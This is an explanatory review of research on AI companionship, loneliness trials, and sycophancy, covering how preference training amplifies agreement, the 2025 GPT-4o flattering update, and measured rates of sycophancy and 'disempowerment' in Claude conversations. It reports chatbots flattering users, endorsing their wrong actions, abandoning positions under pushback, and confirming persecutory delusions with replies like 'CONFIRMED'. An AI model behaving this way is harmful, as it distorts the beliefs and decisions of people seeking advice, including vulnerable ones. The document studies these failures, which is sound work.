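The conversations about emotional topics in that trial had no particular goal. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied personal guidance in a trial with 2,302 participants from the UK. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a comparison group had a casual conversation with it.

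Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than that of the people who had only chatted. The 75% probably overstates the model's influence, because people often ask about something they are already inclined to do and might have done anyway. Even so, it suggests that bad advice would affect what people do.

The lack of a benefit is harder to interpret. Good advice about a pay rise might help someone a lot without changing how cheerful they feel three weeks later. The comparison group also talked to GPT-4o, so any benefit from the conversation itself would not appear as a difference between the groups.

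### Relief after a quarter of an hour

The most favourable results for companionship come from much shorter experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and report how lonely they felt. According to the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026), talking to the chatbot relieved loneliness as well as talking to another person did, and better than the other activities tested.

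The researchers also varied how the chatbot behaved. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness. One that was helpful without being empathetic reduced it slightly, and one that was helpful, friendly and empathetic reduced it most. This makes it less likely that people felt better simply because they had something to do for 15 minutes, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In another of the studies, people talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week, and it also relieved their loneliness.

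Feeling less lonely after a conversation is a real benefit, particularly at two in the morning, but it doesn't necessarily change how often someone gets lonely.

A two-week trial with students tested for the more lasting change. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) designed a chatbot called Sam to be as supportive as relationship research recommends. The 296 first-semester university students either chatted with Sam every day, texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

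Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for those who used the chatbot or kept a journal, according to *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Students sent about eight to ten messages a day to either Sam or the other student, so the number of messages does not explain the difference. The human partner had some advantages that Sam could not match, however good its replies. Another first-year student may know the same lecturers, be just as short of friends and be able to meet for coffee.

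### Starting and stopping

Two larger trials from 2026 come closer to testing whether people are better off with or without these conversations, which the MIT and OpenAI trial could not do.

The first experiment took place in France. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked. The other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365. The people assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, although they tended to find the conversations pleasant.

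This trial provides the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier, though the effect may be very small. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), calculates that 8,000 completed responses would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. A trial that size can provide strong evidence of a change that hardly anyone would notice.

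We also don't know how much of the effect comes from the AI. The participants had to find something personal to talk about every day for four weeks, while the comparison group had no such task. Going over one's problems daily might lower anyone's mood, even without a chatbot. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may in some cases "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". The trial by Kirk and colleagues also suggests that the topic matters, since both groups talked to a chatbot, only the topic differed, and emotional topics had a small disadvantage. The French trial could have separated the two explanations by including a third group that wrote about personal matters each day without AI.

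For the other trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

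Surprisingly, 84.4% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not company. Some wrote that during the break they asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to the AI. A colleague who comes over to fix a spreadsheet may stay to talk about the weekend, and having an AI fix it instead removes that chance to talk. If this explanation is right, the displacement hypothesis applies to a much larger group than companion users.

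The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Both p-values are fairly close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and estimates that only just pass it tend to be too large. The participants also knew they were giving up ChatGPT for two weeks, so they may have expected to feel more sociable and made more plans as a result. The French trial has the same problem, because researchers can't hide from people whether they are talking to a chatbot.

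### A chatbot built for therapy

Unlike general assistants, Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States, is designed to treat people. Heinz and colleagues tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

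Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among the people with depression who used Therabot. Some of that would have happened anyway, because people on the waiting list also improved, though considerably less. Waiting lists tend to make a treatment look more effective than it is, since people who expect help soon may put off looking for it elsewhere. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, whereas most people who use a chatbot at home have no such supervision. The trial still shows that conversations with a language model can accompany a large improvement in people who are ill, when clinicians have designed the system to treat them.

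### Why the results differ

The trials look more contradictory than they are. This table sets out the differences that matter most.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes, or daily for a week | Other activities, other chatbots, a person | Less lonely after chatting |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Texting a student, or a journal | No better than a journal |
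| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder models, political topics | More attachment, no better health |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2 to 3 weeks after one chat | Casual chat with the same model | Most followed advice, no lasting benefit |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks without AI | 1 day without AI | Less lonely without AI |
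| Heinz and colleagues | 4 weeks | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms |

The MIT and OpenAI trial and the French trial can both be right because they used different comparison groups. Fang and colleagues compared ways of using a chatbot, so an effect common to all of them would not appear in their results. Fréget and colleagues compared daily personal conversations with ordinary life, so such an effect would appear in theirs.

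Sample size explains another apparent conflict. Li and colleagues found that students who used a chatbot ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal, while the French participants became lonelier. But with around 100 students in each group, a simple comparison would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, including changes as small as the French trial could detect.

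Short and long experiments also measure different outcomes. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt after a conversation, while most of the longer trials measured how people's lives were going weeks later. Kirk and colleagues measured both in the same people and found that mood improved after talking to a warm model, but health was no different at the end of the month. The relief in the short experiments may therefore be real without leading to any lasting benefit.

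The Therabot result differs mainly because the participants and the product were different. People with severe symptoms have more room to improve than typical adults in a representative sample, who have little depression to begin with. Therabot's designers also built it to change how patients think and behave, while a companion only has to provide conversation the user enjoys. It would be a mistake to cite the Therabot trial as evidence for Replika, or the French trial as evidence against Therabot.

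Most of these trials are also limited because they measure the effect of being told to talk to a chatbot. Many participants would never have chosen to, and they may find the daily conversations more tiresome than someone who looks forward to them. People who seek out a companion might benefit more than the average participant, or they might become more attached and be harmed more. Four weeks may also be too short to detect the loss of friendships.

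## Why do models tell people what they want to hear?

In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, three in four people said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. Advice with that much influence should be honest, and sycophancy makes it less honest. The leading explanation for sycophancy is that preference training rewards answers people like, and people tend to like agreement. Training can turn even a slight preference for agreement among raters into a strong tendency to agree in the model.

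### How training magnifies a preference

In preference training, a second model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. It is called a preference model, and the score it gives each answer is called a reward. The usual formula connecting rewards with choices, the Bradley-Terry model, is a logistic function:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = reward of A − reward of B

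If the rewards are equal, the rater is as likely to pick A as B. As A's reward rises further above B's, the probability P that the rater picks A approaches 100%. Solving for the difference in rewards, d, gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)), so a developer can infer rewards from raters' choices.

Suppose a man writes that his friend has obviously stopped caring about him, because she hasn't answered his last two messages. One answer agrees with him, and the other suggests she may be busy. If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

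The developer then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards, but subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model, because the preference model makes mistakes that an unrestrained model would exploit. Let q be the original probability of agreeing, p the new one and w the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the p that maximizes:

p × d − w × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

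The part in square brackets measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of p:

p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × e^(d/w)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(d/w). With a penalty weight of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the 10th power, or about 58. If a model agreed 20% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to about 14.4. It then agrees about 94% of the time, although raters preferred the agreeing answer only 60% of the time.

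The result depends heavily on the weight of the penalty and on which answer raters prefer. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.1, agreement would rise only from 20% to 27%. If raters had preferred the correcting answer 60% of the time, training with a weight of 0.1 would have cut agreement from 20% to under 0.5%. The model's starting rate also matters. A model that agreed 0.1% of the time before training would end up agreeing about 5% of the time.

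Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this kind of training.) They also show that counting how often raters prefer agreement isn't enough to predict the effect of training, because strong preferences weigh more than mild ones. For example, raters might compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction, preferring nine of them 60% of the time but rejecting the tenth 99% of the time because it is so fawning. The average reward gap between agreeing and correcting would then be slightly negative, so light training would make the model agree less. Heavy training would make it drop the fawning answer and give the other nine much more often.

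To test whether real preference models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to quiz questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of answers raised sycophancy on those questions and lowered it on the others.

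That supports the mechanism, but the 94% in the example is not a forecast. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, and real rewards also reflect other qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. The formula suggests that subtracting 0.41 from the reward of every answer that endorses the man's mistaken belief would keep agreement at 20%. To do this at scale, a developer would need software that reliably recognizes when an answer endorses something false, which is hard when the endorsement is only implied.

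### Do raters prefer agreement?

People who rate models' answers tend to prefer those that match the user's beliefs, but only slightly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset by 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater had chosen, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimized answers to score highly on the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

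A problem with this evidence is that users are often right, in which case agreeing with them is correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used an automated grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three sets of human choices: the Anthropic dataset, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects ratings from people in five countries.

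In the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data, the two answers in many pairs were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, compared with about 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest when the user was right. Results varied for the case closest to bad personal advice, in which the user makes an unjustified claim about morals or other people. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Anthropic data, but slightly less often in Community Alignment.

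Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They are right that raters don't reward flattery everywhere, but a weak preference could still matter, since 59% is close to the 60% that produced such a large change in the example. A lot depends on whether the preference model learns to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement. If it learns only that raters usually prefer agreement, it will also reward agreeing with users who are wrong.

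Sycophancy may also depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that it gets worse when people rate answers to their own messages, because someone with a mistaken belief will often prefer an answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested this. Data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on their own conversations, are consistent with the idea, but that dataset differs from the others in many ways.

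Replacing human raters with a language model does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values they expected to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and wrote grading instructions that either emphasized or played down each one. A small model trained with the instructions that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with the instructions that played them down. The effect is modest, especially for values chosen because they were expected to produce it.

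### The GPT-4o update

A change in the mix of rewards seems to have caused the best-known case of sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

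OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing how much each reward counts can make a model more flattering, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, while the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it 0.5 higher. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and the thumbs reward for 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. If the two count equally, it scores 0.10 higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

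The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs reward. In an earlier statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

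OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that change contributed. The company also noticed that saved memories about a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models and also found that information about the user can have this effect. Placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training.

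### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask a flattering model about their quarrels. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One of their sources was a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, which The Decoder recounts, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

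The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the author in 51% of them. That figure alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement, because tossing a coin would give about the same result. The results on 3,027 general requests for advice are stronger evidence. Human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was reported as 48% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.

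To find out how such answers affect people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On scales from 1 to 7, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

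The effects were about one and a half to three times as large in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one. These judgements did not differ significantly with the reply's tone (warm or mechanical) or its stated source (a person or an AI). The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

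Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic model. In the live conversations they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with a similar question. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". Preference training uses ratings like these, and in real use people have also tended to give more thumbs-up ratings to conversations that risk distorting their judgement. A model could even learn to flatter only the kinds of user who reward flattery.

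The experiments can't show how much of the gap is due to flattery, because every model either approved or disapproved. Criticism from the disapproving model may have made people more contrite than they would have been with no advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they reconciled. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), explains that the team chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. People may be harder to sway about a marriage, or they may have more to lose if a model sways them.

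### Training a model to be warm

Sycophancy can also increase without any ratings from users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their meaning. They trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

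The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." People who ask for personal advice often sound sad and state mistaken beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies to check whether retraining on any new style would do the same damage. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

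One explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and a model that imitates their warmth learns to avoid contradiction too. The training method also partly explains the result, because the replies were rewritten in a warm style that included "validating language", which could easily make a model agree more. But the rewritten replies were supposed to keep the original facts, so the researchers did not directly teach the models to make mistakes.

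This finding is consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who changed only the tone of a verdict and found no effect on people's judgements of the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for tone and found that the verdicts changed too. A warm tone may therefore do little harm in itself, while training a model to adopt one makes its content less reliable. We don't know how large this effect is in commercial products, whose developers use more elaborate training and can reward accuracy at the same time.

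### How often Claude flatters people who ask for guidance

In an April 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic estimated how common sycophancy is in ordinary use. It sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from different users, about 639,000. In 37,657 of them, someone asked what to do in their own life. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%. Anthropic then used an automated grader to check for signs of sycophancy, such as giving more praise than an idea deserved or abandoning a position when the user objected.

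The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People ask about relationships more than spirituality, so relationships accounted for more of the sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total judging by the figures. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

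Claude was also sycophantic more often when people argued with it, in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back compared with 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic offers this as one reason why sycophancy was so common in relationship advice, since people pushed back in 21% of those conversations and in 15% of the others on average. But a 6-point difference in pushback, multiplied by a 9-point difference in sycophancy, explains only about half a percentage point of the 16-point gap between relationship advice and the overall rate. Unless pushback has a far stronger effect in conversations about relationships, most of the gap must have another cause. A plausible one is that Claude gets only one side of the story.

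Anthropic used these patterns to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote artificial conversations in which users criticized Claude's assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail, and had Claude produce two answers to each. Another copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written principles for the model. This resembles the training described earlier, except that the rater is a language model rather than a person.

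To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship guidance, and sycophancy also fell on other topics. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

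The improvement may be real, but Anthropic can't say that the new training data caused it, because many other things changed between the two models. The halving also applies to conversations chosen for being difficult, so it doesn't measure how much the 25% rate fell in everyday use.

Another weakness is that the study used a Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade Claude's answers. Staff checked only a small number of its decisions by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. If Claude models tend to overlook a subtle kind of flattery, that flattery could earn a good grade in training and then go unnoticed in the test. Independent human graders would give a more reliable result if they saw the old and new answers without knowing which was which.

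### When agreement is good support

A chatbot that never validated anyone would be a poor source of support. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 adults in the United States who used general assistants for emotional support, and followed some of them over several months. Participants valued being able to share their troubles at once and without judgement, and several said it helped them put their feelings into words. One did not want to tire her friends by always complaining. Participants also worried that a chatbot that heard only their side, and approved of it, was distorting their view of events.

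A chatbot can validate a person's feelings without endorsing their conclusions. Suppose a woman whose sister has asked for a third loan tells a chatbot that she feels used. The chatbot can reply that many people would feel the same, since she has explained what happened and how it affected her. But it can't determine whether the sister is exploiting her, because it has only her account. If she decides not to lend the money, the chatbot should respect that choice as hers to make, though it can still mention a consequence she may have overlooked.

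In practice the line is harder to draw, because people often take neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that sympathizes and says nothing about the sister's side may leave the woman more certain that she is right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they say it is not yet known whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

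Disagreeing too readily can also do harm. If a woman describes a partner who reads her messages and controls her money, a chatbot that urges her to consider his point of view could talk her out of a justified fear. A test that counts only sycophancy would not flag that reply. The grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has a separate label for replies that strongly challenge a valid claim. Anthropic's study reports how often Claude was too agreeable, but not how often it was too critical, so we can't tell whether the newer models reduced one error by making more of the other.

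## How often do conversations go seriously wrong?

Anthropic estimated that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but that figure includes minor lapses, such as praising an idea more than it deserved. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often something worse happens, using about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Software read the conversations so that the researchers didn't see individual chats. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

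Researchers measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Suppose a woman tells Claude that her boyfriend has started going out without her. If Claude declares that he is cheating, she may come to believe something false, which they call reality distortion. If she asks whether to forgive him and Claude tells her that self-respect matters more than loyalty, she may set aside her own values, which is value judgement distortion. If Claude writes a breakup message that she sends unchanged, she may do something she wouldn't have chosen for herself, which is action distortion.

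A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the conversations on a scale from none to severe, after a smaller model had removed those with no relevance, such as most requests for help with code. It was to grade reality distortion as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. For value judgements, one example of a severe case in its instructions was a user who asked "Do you think I'm a good person?" more than 40 times. Severe action distortion meant handing over decisions in many areas of life. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

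| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Vulnerability describes the user's situation and is not itself a distortion. A severe grade means something like an acute crisis. Conversations with more vulnerable users had higher rates of overall disempowerment potential.

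The rates varied widely by topic. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions. For relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8% according to the paper and nearer 9.5% on a chart published by Anthropic. For health and wellness, it was around 5%. Someone asking about a breakup therefore faces a much higher risk than the overall rate, although most of these cases were moderate rather than severe.

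Claude risked distorting users' beliefs more often by agreeing with their suspicions than by inventing facts, which was rare. Most commonly, these suspicions were about what another person was thinking. In some conversations about dating, Claude wrote the exact messages to send and said when to send them, and users kept returning for the next one. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages, and seldom disputed them. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy won't be enough, which seems right because a person can let a model make a decision for them even if it never flatters them.

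### Potential and actual harm

A conversation can have high disempowerment potential without doing any harm. A man who asks Claude to write a difficult letter to his father may send it unchanged and be glad he did because it says what he feels. Claude's guess about a user's boyfriend may also be correct. The researchers couldn't see what users truly valued or what happened after most conversations, so they graded the risk of harm rather than harm itself.

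They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), users had acted on Claude's words in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent messages Claude drafted, then come back to complain that "it wasn't me".

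Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. But grading errors could also make the rates too high. The 0.048% is about 720 conversations, a tenth of the roughly 7,200 that the grader had already marked as moderate or severe for reality distortion. If the grader wrongly marked one in ten of those as showing signs of actual harm, errors could account for the whole figure. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check this part of the grading against.

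The researchers checked the main grades more thoroughly, comparing 350 grades from 50 conversations with one person's judgement. The grader chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level matters a lot for rare categories. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if the grader wrongly graded a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total.

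Other mistakes lower the count. In a test, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The grader also made errors of its own. It was meant to flag users who treated Claude as their master, but it flagged some who had told Claude to call them "Master". The study gives good reason to think severe cases are a small minority, but we shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 1 in 1,300 and, say, 1 in 3,000.

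### Did the problem grow during 2025?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't explain the whole increase.

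A change in who rates conversations, or why, could explain the increase in the share of rated conversations that are potentially disempowering. Suppose 100 people each rate one conversation in a month. Fifty of them do so to complain that Claude got something wrong, and five of the 100 conversations are potentially disempowering. If a better model cuts the complaints to 20 and everything else stays the same, the potentially disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%, although the number of such conversations hasn't changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a fault in a new model would probably have caused a sudden jump.

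In the same data, users gave conversations with disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's words and seemed to regret it, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. We should expect this, because people who hold a false belief don't know it is false. A developer that relied on ratings would therefore learn about actions users regretted, such as sending a disastrous text message, but miss false beliefs, such as belief in an imaginary conspiracy.

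The researchers also tested a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. So it didn't favour disempowering answers, as users apparently did, but training Claude with it wouldn't have made them less common either.

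### How many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis?

OpenAI has published a different kind of estimate, which counts people whose messages suggest they are in trouble, regardless of how ChatGPT replies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations, and mania is a state of extreme energy and excitement. About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the three groups overlap.

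ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people, as The Decoder calculated. That rate is close to the 0.076% of Claude conversations with severe potential for reality distortion, but OpenAI counted people by the state they seemed to be in, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, mainly by what Claude did.

The 560,000 figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because any group of people that large will include some who are in a manic episode. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, we would need to know at least whether new episodes are more common among its users than among similar people who don't use it. OpenAI's count could rise for a good reason, if more people in a crisis felt able to say so. The count could also stay the same while ChatGPT made existing illnesses worse.

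We also don't know how many of the 560,000 were really in a crisis. OpenAI compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. Suppose that 5,000 of every 10 million users show real signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system finds 4,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 3,000 people, it flags about 7,000 in total, which is 0.07% of users. More than four in ten of those flags are false alarms, and the system misses 1,000 people who show real signs.

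OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had made answers that fell short of the company's guidelines less common than they were with the August 2025 version. The drop was 65% in difficult conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 65% in those about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations and found that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion.

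Those reductions are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't say how common bad answers had been in everyday use. A 65% reduction could be a drop from 10% of answers to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The figures also measure how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's guidelines, so they don't show whether users fared any better. OpenAI warned that later estimates may not be comparable with these, since it keeps revising how it defines and detects such conversations.

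### How a long conversation can feed a delusion

A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite evidence against it. News stories have described people who became deluded while talking to a chatbot for weeks, and several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to such delusions. Sharma and colleagues found conversations that seem to fit this description. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users said that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users treated each answer as further proof.

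A person who reasons sensibly from a false assumption about a chatbot can end up almost certain of something untrue. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 19. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with his suspicion if it is true as if it is false, so he doubles the odds each time the chatbot agrees. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 19, or a 63% chance, and after ten they are 1,024 to 19, or 98%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him either way, its answers are not evidence, and his estimate should still be 5%. Real delusions don't develop by arithmetic, so this example is only an illustration.

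Doctors have described several such patients in case reports. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to a London emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Shah and Morrin report that a chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but they attribute the episode itself to drugs.

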